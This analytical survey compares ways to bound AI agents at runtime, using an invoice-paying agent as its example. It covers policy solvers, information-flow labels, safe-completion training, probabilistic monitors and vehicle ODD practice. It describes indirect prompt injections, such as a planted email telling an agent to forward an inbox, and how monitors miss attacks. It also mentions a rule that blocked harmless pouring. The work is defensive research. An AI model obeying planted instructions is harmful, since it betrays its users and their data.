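Writing a policy for every request would be tedious, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy must also allow Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow messages to that name only. A later email contains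 a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the drafting model might propose a change that allows it.

Progent therefore has a solver compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise needs approval. For the invoice agent, lowering the limit from £500 to £200 would pass this test, but adding an account to L would not.

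Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). Both test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, the rates fell to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every policy expansion. When a careful person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed a decision.

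Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Progent*'s tests left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel. Such attacks stay within what the policy allows, so rules over tool calls cannot stop them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

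*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response such as stopping or asking the user. One sample rule requires confirmation before a transfer to anyone outside the user's family. Without rules, a simulated household robot completed as much as 79% of the hazardous instructions in one of ten categories. With hand-written rules, it completed none in any category, while the share of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for a typical run.

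The results for a coding agent are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent reached the point of running code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those. In two categories they flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. In the other 23 categories, they flagged 91%. People inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it does not measure the false alarm rate in everyday use.

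Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that answers each proposed call with allow, prompt or deny, and logs the decision before the tool starts. They report no quantitative tests. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent may send a reply without review if its confidence is at least 0.9, and the model supplies that number as an argument of the call. The runtime can read this number as exactly as a payment amount, but no bank or other outside party has a record to check it against. A strict envelope would need values from a source other than the model whose actions it limits.

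### Tracking where data came from

Software that detects hostile content has to judge what a text is meant to do. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, instead records where the text came from and limits what text from that source may influence.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, FIDES, built at Microsoft. Every piece of data carries two labels. The first marks it as trusted or untrusted, and data derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. The second lists who may read the data, and derived data may be read only by people who are on the list of every source. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read the payroll file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Before a tool call with real consequences, the runtime checks that nothing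 untrusted influenced the call. It can also check that every recipient is on the data's list of readers before the data leaves.

Applied directly, this scheme would prevent the invoice agent from ever paying an invoice it had read. A language model bases each step on the whole conversation so far, so one outside email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping outside text in variables. The planning model sees a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool, but does not see the text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it in a fixed form, such as whether the email contains an invoice, yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer wrong, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the planner. The planner may also read a variable in full, but the planner then loses its trusted status.

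Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside, and the program cannot depend on what the tools later return. If a step such as sending a message involves sensitive data, CaMeL can block it or ask the user, according to TechSpot. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed CaMeL after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress".

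On AgentDojo, an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o followed 152 planted instructions. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and two simpler designs with label checks on, none of them followed any. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of its attacks uses. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a firm that labels its own mail and files won't have a list of future attacks to work from.

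The checks also stop a good deal of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the checks caused no loss for the simpler agent and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The loss in banking has a different cause. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, but reading the file removes the agent's permission to move money. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. Paying invoices is similar work, so the firm should expect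 its own result to be closer to the banking row than to the others.

For CaMeL, Debenedetti and colleagues report 77% of AgentDojo's tasks completed, against 84% without protection. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because an unprotected agent that spends money needs a person to approve each consequential step, and the usual tables leave this out. When they counted only tasks completed without any approval, using the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner that uses the rules and labels to avoid opening outside text unnecessarily.

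FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not information that leaks through the agent's choice of action, as when a cash shortage leads it to offer a supplier the 28th instead of the 14th. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost any outgoing call after the agent had read something confidential. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that, on its own test cases, FIDES missed 23 of 40 flows that ran through such choices and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no outside data had reached the action. NeuroTaint, the rival system that the paper introduces, missed three and wrongly flagged one.

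Other recent systems track individual arguments. Agent-Sentry, for instance, checks whether untrusted sources influenced a call's sensitive arguments, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Finer tracking tends to slow the agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this delay as an open problem, along with the lack of principled rules for when a label may be relaxed.

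### Judging the answer instead of the asker

An agent that answers questions often has no payee or amount to check. Developers used to train models to refuse requests that looked malicious and answer the rest, which meant guessing the asker's purpose, as intent classifiers do. A display technician and someone building a bomb may use the same words to ask how much energy it takes to ignite a firework composition.

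In August 2025 OpenAI published an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* and used it for GPT-5. During training, a grader scores each answer for safety, under OpenAI's content policy, and for helpfulness. The model's reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

As an illustration with invented numbers, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, which are multiplied together. Exact ignition figures might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and general safety advice that points the user to the manufacturer's instructions 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model learns to give the most useful answer that would be acceptable no matter who asked.

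OpenAI compared models trained in this way with models trained to refuse, using requests it had sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (useful for good or ill). The new method made answers safer, especially for dual-use requests, and more helpful overall. When the new models failed, the harm was less severe. The drawback is that the honest technician gets only general advice and has to find the figures elsewhere.

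The safety of an answer is not strictly readable either, since someone has to judge the text. But the whole text is in the record, so two reviewers can compare it with a written policy, which they cannot do with a stranger's purpose. Judging the answer instead of the purpose replaces an attribute that the record does not establish with one that a monitor can infer. For the invoice agent, the monitor would check whether a reply reveals a supplier's bank details rather than whether the person asking is a fraudster. Training alone makes bad answers rarer, but it does not give the firm such a check, trigger a fallback or log a decision.

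### What readable rules miss

The strict view deletes "the sender is honest" from the envelope because the runtime cannot observe it, but the agent still depends on that condition. On the permissive reading of an envelope, the agent then appears safe with dishonest senders, although the deletion has not made it so. Costa and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all assume that the user is trustworthy. Each paper states this assumption in its threat model, which lists the attacks that the system is meant to withstand, but nothing monitors it while the agent runs. FIDES, for example, would label a message from the finance manager's account as trusted even if a thief had typed it.

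A readable substitute can also permit the harm it was meant to prevent. Under the small policy above, a thief can have £480 sent to an approved account. In one of the AgentDojo banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the payment descriptions because outsiders had written them. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The labels were correct, since everything the agent had read was trusted, but the amount was weak evidence for the decision.

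Rules are also limited by what their writers anticipated. When Wang and colleagues had o1 write the AgentSpec rules, those rules caught 87% of risky programs that the model had not seen. But a rule to protect system configuration files recognised only the files named in its examples, and another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned a robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant. Anticipating risks is harder for tools that accept arbitrary input. A rule can check the amount and payee in a payment call, but a call to run a program can do almost anything, so the rule has to analyse the code. Progent does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, where the arguments give only a position.

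In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the more general objection that no single layer of rules can certify an agent, because the relevant facts become available at different times. The user's instructions and the policy are known before the agent looks at the world, the state of the world is known only afterwards, and the course of an action is known only while it is under way. This is a good argument against checking a request once and then letting the agent run, but it has less force against rules that the runtime evaluates at every call, as Progent's are. The paper's second layer tests whether the agent is inside its ODD, but it uses an estimate of the state of the world, which a strict envelope would not admit.

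### Deny by default, reversible actions and narrower tasks

A defender of the strict view can answer much of this by blocking any action that no rule allows and sending unanticipated actions to a person. However, this default is easy to get wrong. Jin and colleagues write that ambiguous cases in Agentao fail closed, yet their published procedure allows any call that matches no rule if its tool does not require confirmation. A developer who adds a tool and forgets to require confirmation therefore permits every call to it that no rule covers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, warns that hand-written lists of permitted actions fail silently.

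Blocking by default also generates approval requests, and people who face too many of them start approving without reading. Origin labels reduce the number of requests. In the o3-mini tests of Kolluri and colleagues, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. It needed 32 with label checks and 19 with FIDES. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so a user who receives an email listing ten jobs approves the email instead of each job. This saves nine interruptions, but the safety of all ten jobs then depends on how carefully the user read the email.

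Restricting the agent to actions that people can undo helps when the rules get a case wrong. Suppose the firm caps payments at £2,000 a day, which the runtime can enforce by reading a running total. A thief who satisfies every other rule and goes unnoticed for a week can take at most £14,000. If the firm also holds each payment for seven days before releasing it, a manager who finds the thief's message in the sent folder within the week can cancel them all. The hold gives the manager time to act on the message, though it doesn't make the message easier to recognise, and suppliers wait a week longer for their money. Nobody can recall a message once a stranger has read it, so the reversible option for outgoing mail is to have the agent write a draft and a person send it.

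The firm can also narrow the task until outside text no longer decides what the agent does. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on 84 cases from WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or votes on simulated websites. Attackers hijacked an unprotected agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never hijacked Prudentia, and it needed no approvals, because nothing written on the page affected which button it had to press. The invoice agent could work similarly if it paid only invoices that match an order in the firm's own system, and took the amount and account number from there. An email could then prompt a payment but not redirect it. However, the agent would have to pass on every invoice with a changed price, a part delivery or a query attached. An ordinary payments program could already handle the rest.

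## The case for including estimated attributes with stated error rates

The strict view keeps an envelope checkable by limiting what the agent may do. A second view allows attributes that the runtime can only estimate, such as "the request is fraudulent", as long as the envelope's author states how often the estimate is wrong and what the agent does when the estimate is uncertain.

Vehicles rely on estimates too. A camera records pixels, and a learned model infers from them that a pedestrian or a runway is ahead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model gives each detection a confidence score, and the study counted only detections that scored above 0.695. The model made an error in about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images,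 a rate that could be measured because the position of each runway was known. Clause 7.2 of the ISO draft requires a vehicle to be aware of an attribute's value, which is less than being certain of it. On this view, an estimate of fraud is as admissible as an estimate of a runway, provided its error rate is known.

An entry in the invoice agent's envelope might look like this, with invented figures:

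- Attribute: verdict of the firm's fraud classifier, version 3.
- Permitted value: not flagged.
- Error rates: misses 5% of frauds and flags 1% of honest requests.
- Measured on: 36,000 genuine requests from January to June, and 400 simulated frauds.
- If flagged, or if there is no verdict: a member of staff phones the sender.

### Three layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture that relies on estimates. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody who is resting. A language model writes the plan, and three layers check it at different times.

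The user layer checks the plan against the request, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer then checks whether the surroundings are within the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a badly lit corridor at reduced speed. While the robot moves, the functional layer stops it if a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, this layer reports the problem upwards so the robot can get a new plan.

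Each layer has a contract that states how likely its guarantee is to hold if its assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

The ODD in the middle layer has five dimensions. The right-hand column below adds possible counterparts for the invoice agent.

| Dimension | Care-home robot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles | Systems and accounts the agent can reach |
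| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | Whether the runtime could open the attachment |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy | Time of day, end of the financial year |
| Governance | Who may authorise what, and where | Whether the sender may approve this payment |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | Whether a reply would expose a colleague's pay |

The first three dimensions follow existing ODD standards. Bensalem and colleagues add the other two because an institution may forbid an action that the robot can physically perform. These two are the hardest to estimate, and the paper reports no experiments.

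The operational layer uses its sensors to estimate the state of the world and the probability that this state lies outside the ODD. The probability helps to set safety margins, but the layer's output is always yes or no, and the same estimate always produces the same output, so an auditor can replay a decision. ASAM's binary boundary can be used with uncertain evidence in the same way. Inside the ODD, the layer also sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. If an evening request is doubtful, for example, the invoice agent might still be allowed to prepare the payment but not release it.

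### Combining the layers' probabilities

Suppose the user layer's guarantee holds in 99% of runs. In 98% of those runs the operational layer's guarantee holds as well, and in 97% of the runs where both hold, so does the functional layer's. The probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U, O) = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

so about one run in 17 fails somewhere. This result is exact and does not require the layers to fail independently.

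If the firm has instead measured each layer separately over all runs, the same figures mean that the layers fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of runs, with an unknown overlap. In the worst case the failures never coincide, and 6% of runs fail:

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

If the layers' failures overlap completely, only 3% of runs fail, so the true value lies between 0.94 and 0.97. The choice between separate and conditional probabilities matters more for weaker layers. The paper's illustrative robot has separate probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which guarantee only that the overall probability is at least 0.77. Its conditional probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 multiply to 0.857.

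The paper presents one of its formulas as a tighter lower bound when it is an upper bound, which could mislead a certifier. The formula adds the probabilities of two layers failing together to the simple bound, which overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. It gives 0.830, while the paper's exact formula gives 0.826 on the same figures, and a lower bound cannot exceed the exact value. The 0.857 should also have matched the 0.826, since both come from exact formulas, so the illustrative inputs cannot all describe the same robot.

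More seriously, nobody yet has reliable inputs for any of these formulas. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical guarantees do not apply, because each step of an agent depends on the previous ones and a single language model may sit behind several layers. Developers also have to measure everything again when they change the model. The paper therefore offers the formulas as a target for certification. Even with perfect inputs, the formulas would cover only requests from authorised users, which is the user layer's assumption. They would not cover requests from a thief who has the finance manager's password.

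### Whether an agent needs three layers

According to the paper's title, three layers are structurally required, but the appendix limits this claim to designs that meet three conditions. The system must certify intent and policy before it observes the world, the state of the world only after observing it, and movement while it is happening. Three stages follow from these conditions almost by definition. Bensalem and colleagues do not claim that a single component is logically impossible, but if one ran all three checks at the right times, they would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries.

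Auditing is still a good reason to separate checks, however many there are. When the boundaries between them are explicit, an outsider can measure each check separately and find the weak one.

The first condition suits a robot better than an office agent. The reason for it is that physical actions are usually irreversible, so a later check comes too late. But the invoice agent can open an email without moving any money, and it often has to. When a colleague writes "please pay the attached", the agent cannot tell what the colleague wants until it has read the attachment, so it has to check intent after the first observation but before the first payment. The third stage also has no obvious office counterpart, because the agent has no ongoing movement to correct once it has sent a bank transfer.

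### From a probability to a decision

An estimate becomes useful to the runtime once someone has chosen the probability at which it should intervene. The choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that conditions are outside the envelope, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the action proceed has an expected cost of pM, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The runtime should therefore intervene when

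pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The runtime should intervene even though 99% of requests at the threshold are harmless.

In the earlier example of rare misuse, a flagged request had a 0.0094 probability of being fraudulent. Suppose a false alarm costs the firm £5 in staff time for a phone call, and a missed fraud costs it the whole payment.

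| Payment | Threshold | Flagged request, p = 0.0094 |
|---|---|---|
| £120 | 5 / 125 = 0.040 | Pay |
| £4,800 | 5 / 4,805 = 0.001 | Phone first |

The break-even payment is about £526. A monitor whose flags are wrong 99 times in 100 is therefore still useful, but only for payments above that amount. The firm could write this into the envelope as a condition that combines the attribute the monitor estimates with the payment amount, which is read directly.

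### Calibration and abstention

The threshold works only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often fraud occurs. For example, about 1 in 100 of the requests it scores at 0.01 should be fraudulent. If 2% of the requests it scores at 0.005 are fraudulent, a threshold of 0.01 lets all of those requests through when it should stop them. Neural networks are prone to this kind of error, and Dario and colleagues note that they are often overconfident when wrong.

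Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If 1 request in 10,000 is fraudulent, a monitor that assigns 0.0001 to every request is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish fraudulent requests from legitimate ones. An envelope therefore needs to include both the monitor's calibration and its error rates.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If the monitor is calibrated, batches of 1,000 requests scored at 0.01 should average ten frauds, but anything from four to 16 in one batch would be unsurprising. At 200 requests a day and one fraud in 10,000, the firm would wait about 500 days to see ten frauds, whatever their scores. It will have to pool data with other firms or simulate attacks, though simulated attacks may not resemble real ones.

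The firm also has to learn eventually which requests were fraudulent, and it usually does, because a supplier complains or the real manager finds the message. No comparable event reveals whether a classifier judged sensitivity correctly, so a developer can report only how often the classifier agrees with human raters.

A monitor can also abstain, which means declining to decide and passing the case to someone with better evidence. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs the firm £200 in late fees and lost goodwill, a missed fraud costs £4,800, and a phone call costs £5 whatever the answer. The cheapest action then depends on p:

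- below about 0.001, pay, because 4,800p is less than 5
- above 0.975, block, because 200(1 − p) is less than 5
- in between, phone the sender

The middle range is very wide when asking a question has few drawbacks. It shrinks as calls become slower or staff stop listening properly. The envelope also needs a default for when the monitor has no estimate because a service is down or the message is in an unknown format. Given the same trade-offs, that default should probably be a phone call.

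### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT cannot observe a user's age, and anyone can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI estimates age for a very large number of people. In *Building towards age prediction*, published in September 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses an account's age, the hours and patterns of use, and the age the user gave to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. If OpenAI isn't confident or lacks information, it defaults to the safer experience. Since August 2026 that has been ChatGPT for Teens, where OpenAI also places anyone the system estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT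 for Teens*, 2026). The account keeps working, with limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

The age estimate can change, so an adult's account may move into teen mode after months of normal use. The user then receives an email and can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. Once they verify it, OpenAI stops estimating their age.

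The system thus has an estimate, a cautious default and a way to correct mistakes, but neither the January announcement nor the help page states an error rate. The only public figure is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people.

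There is no matching figure for adults wrongly placed in teen mode, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes such cases and users' complaints that verification invades their privacy. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so each percentage point of adults misclassified as teens would affect around nine million people. Without both error rates, outsiders can't judge how OpenAI weighs the risk of restricting adults against the risk of leaving children unprotected.

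An independent test suggests that misses are common, at least for some accounts. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, used accounts registered to adults over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers worked through prepared prompts, so their hours and habits may not have looked like a teenager's. The result therefore does not give a miss rate for real teenagers, but it does show that stating an age in the conversation was not enough to trigger the default.

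The default also applies only when the system is unsure, so a child whom the model confidently classifies as an adult doesn't get it. Appeals have a similar gap, because an adult in teen mode has restrictions to complain about and a 15-year-old with an adult account does not. Appeals therefore correct false alarms but not misses, and a company that estimated its error rates from appeals would count only the false alarms. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky also ask how well OpenAI detects logged-out teenagers, who have no account history for the model to read.

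### Error rates that stop being true

An error rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for others. In OffTopicEval, a benchmark cited by Bensalem and colleagues, language models without a dedicated monitor failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 71% when the testers altered the requests to get past the models. The invoice agent receives one hijacked request every 50 days on average. At a miss rate of 5%, one gets through about every 1,000 days. If the rate rose to 71%, one would get through about every 70 days, but the envelope would still state 5%.

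A defender of estimates can reply that the envelope should state two miss rates, one for ordinary use and one under deliberate attack, and that both should expire when the developer changes the model. This would matter for the permission classifiers that some coding agents already use to decide which commands need approval. The firm can also have staff check a random sample of the requests that the monitor passed. This will reveal a rise in common errors, but if only one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the sample would need to be very large to reveal missed frauds. The firm can keep the readable limits as well, because a cap of £2,000 a day still limits the damage if the classifier's stated error rate turns out to be wrong.

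### Domains described in human terms

Even an accurately estimated attribute may be a poor predictor of when the system fails. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that engineers describe an operating domain in human terms, such as fog or road type, while a learned model works on arrays of numbers. Fog may affect the model less than it affects a driver, and the model may fail in conditions that a driver handles easily. In the paper's example, an object detector mistakes street art on a building for a bus. The paper also cites the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept reclassifying a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle and lost track of where she was going. It warns that a more detailed domain description can create false confidence.

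Their objection applies to readable attributes too, since an exact rainfall figure doesn't help if rain isn't what makes the model fail. They propose probing the trained model to find the domain in which it works, then monitoring that domain. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and each round of retraining may move that domain's boundary.

Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for aircraft landing, including limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a published dataset met those limits. They discarded the rest before training, then tested three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the ODD. To detect unfamiliar images, the second measured four properties, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejected values at the extremes of the training data. The third compared the model's internal values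 with those it had produced during correct detections.

The percentages below follow from their results on ordinary test images, where the model was wrong on 20% overall.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

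The model was wrong on 22% of the images outside the ODD limits and on 20% of those inside, so knowing whether an image crossed the human boundary barely helped predict whether the model would fail. This is one small model on synthetic images, but the pattern is what Ryan and McDermid would predict. The monitor of internal values did better because it examined how the model processed the image. Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of correct results, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

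Checking for unfamiliar inputs is more useful when conditions change. With light random noise added to the images, the second monitor rejected every image that the model got wrong, but also nearly every image that the model got right. On images with a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about one error in six. The monitor of internal values performed poorly on noisy images, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. At the heaviest noise level, it caught 6% of errors.

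The firm can compare incoming mail with the requests on which it measured the fraud classifier, which helps it judge whether the stated error rates still apply. It cannot compare the mail with everything its language model learned from. An invoice in a new language or file format would look unfamiliar, and the agent would ask a person. But if a thief copied one of the manager's old messages, the copy would look familiar, and the firm would need evidence from outside the message to catch him, such as the manager's answer on a known phone number.

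## The case for including unobservable conditions assured by other means

The manager's answer on the phone is evidence that was never available to the agent's runtime. On a third view of operating envelopes, such evidence can support a condition that the runtime can neither read nor estimate. The condition stays in the envelope, backed by a contract, a locked setting, a periodic check or an attestation instead of a measurement. An attestation is a statement by a named person or body that a condition holds.

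An envelope defines when the runtime should stop, and it also shows customers, insurers and regulators where the developer's safety evidence applies. This view rests on the second use. If the firm tested its invoice agent only on requests that staff had actually sent, the results do not cover stolen accounts. An envelope that omits "the account's owner sent the request" because no sensor can detect it wrongly implies that they do.

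The size of the error depends on how often the condition fails. Let h be the rate of wrongful payments when the condition holds, g the rate when it fails, and q the share of requests for which it fails. Then

overall rate = (1 − q)h + qg

Suppose the agent makes a wrongful payment on 1 in 50,000 genuine requests, hijackers send 1 in 10,000 of all requests, and the agent pays every hijacker. The overall rate of wrongful payments is then about 1 in 8,300, six times the rate in tests. Making the agent perfect on genuine requests would lower the overall rate only to 1 in 10,000, while a sign-in system that stopped nine in ten hijackers would lower it to about 1 in 33,000. If the envelope omits the condition that requests are genuine, readers would not learn from it that the sign-in system matters more than the agent.

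*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) uses the ODD in this way. Its argument for a vehicle's safety relies on models of traffic and of how often dangerous events occur, so engineers have to show that the models are valid within the ODD and, separately, that the vehicle stays within it.

A condition that an author leaves out can remain as an unwritten assumption. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people, most of them at carmakers and their suppliers. The interviewees wanted engineers to label assumptions about a system's surroundings as assumptions, and said that engineers do not always do this. The paper cites one definition of context that includes people's roles, beliefs and intentions, which sensors do not measure.

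If an envelope can include conditions that nobody measures, the list could grow without limit. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* warns that very detailed descriptions can become intractable, and *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* recommends focusing on the aspects that matter most for safety. Under the formula's rough test, a condition belongs in the envelope if its failure would noticeably raise the overall rate of harm, as hijacked accounts do.

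### Four ways to keep a vehicle inside its ODD

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes four strategies for preventing a vehicle from leaving its ODD. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project, summarises them. In the table, the speed limit is Warg's example and the other entries are illustrations.

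| Strategy | Vehicle | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the system | Top speed of 60 km/h | No tool for changing a supplier's bank details |
| Check before accepting the task | No snow forecast for the journey | User signs in with a hardware key |
| Define the condition statically | Only roads that bar pedestrians | Only UK suppliers on the approved list |
| Measure during operation | Rainfall | Size of the payment |

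Only the last strategy needs sensors at runtime. With the first, the vehicle cannot exceed 60 km/h, so it needs no trigger for leaving its ODD. The second needs one check before the system takes control.

Each substitute for a sensor can fail in its own way. A sign-in check does not catch a thief who sits down at an unlocked computer an hour later. After a breakdown, someone may be walking on a road that bars pedestrians. The built-in limit is the most dependable of the three because nothing in the outside world can change it, but it can only govern what the system itself does. The firm can remove a tool from its agent, but that does not make the people who write to the agent honest.

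Warg also lists conditions that concern the vehicle's user, such as how long a person needs to take back control. Engineers can estimate this time from user profiles and usage statistics, but the vehicle cannot measure it before requesting a handover. The handover is safe only if the estimate is right. A similar condition for the invoice agent is how quickly staff answer when it needs a decision.

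### Information from road operators

Somebody else may be able to measure what a vehicle cannot. A car approaching a fog bank may be unable to judge how thick the fog is, but a roadside weather station can measure the visibility and transmit it. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir et al., 2023) examines how this could work, as part of the TM4CAD project, which was funded by a research programme of European road authorities. Road operators can help most with conditions beyond the range of a vehicle's sensors, since a warning gives the vehicle time to slow down or hand over control before it reaches them.

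The vehicle then compares the reported visibility with its ODD as it would a reading of its own. Carmakers will rely on such data only if they trust it to be correct, prompt and secure. Road operators have told the project that they cannot reach the necessary coverage and accuracy without reports from the vehicles.

For the invoice agent, the warehouse's delivery log has the same role as the weather station. The log would also qualify under the strict view, since the runtime can read it, but the envelope then depends on how carefully warehouse staff keep it. If they mark lorries as unloaded before opening them, the agent will pay for missing goods even though every attribute appears to be in order.

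### Keeping the driver in control

Rules for driver assistance go further by accepting that some conditions will remain undetected. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the EU as document 2024/2689, covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. According to its introduction, a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times.

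The definition of "system boundaries" includes "verifiable or measurable" limits set by the manufacturer, and also any conditions that affect the system's ability to work as intended. The conditions in the second group don't have to be measurable. The system counts as active when it "considers itself" to be within its boundaries and is assisting the driver, so it can be active when it is actually outside them.

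The regulation relies on an attentive driver instead of a sensor for every condition. Attention is also hard to observe, so the system checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to warnings, the system stops the car. UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, so a driver may look at the road while thinking about something else. The regulation therefore still depends on a condition that the system can only partly observe. The regulation also warns that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works.

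The regulation also words its requirements differently depending on the evidence available. It uses "shall" for requirements that the system has to meet in every relevant test, "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting, and "shall be designed to" for those that assessors can verify more easily by examining the design than by testing performance. An agent's envelope could similarly distinguish a cap that the runtime enforces from a precaution that only a review of the sign-in system can confirm.

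This precedent is limited to systems with a supervisor, so it does not cover an agent that pays invoices overnight with nobody supervising it. ISO's draft likewise lets a human safety operator monitor ODD attributes during trials, but not afterwards.

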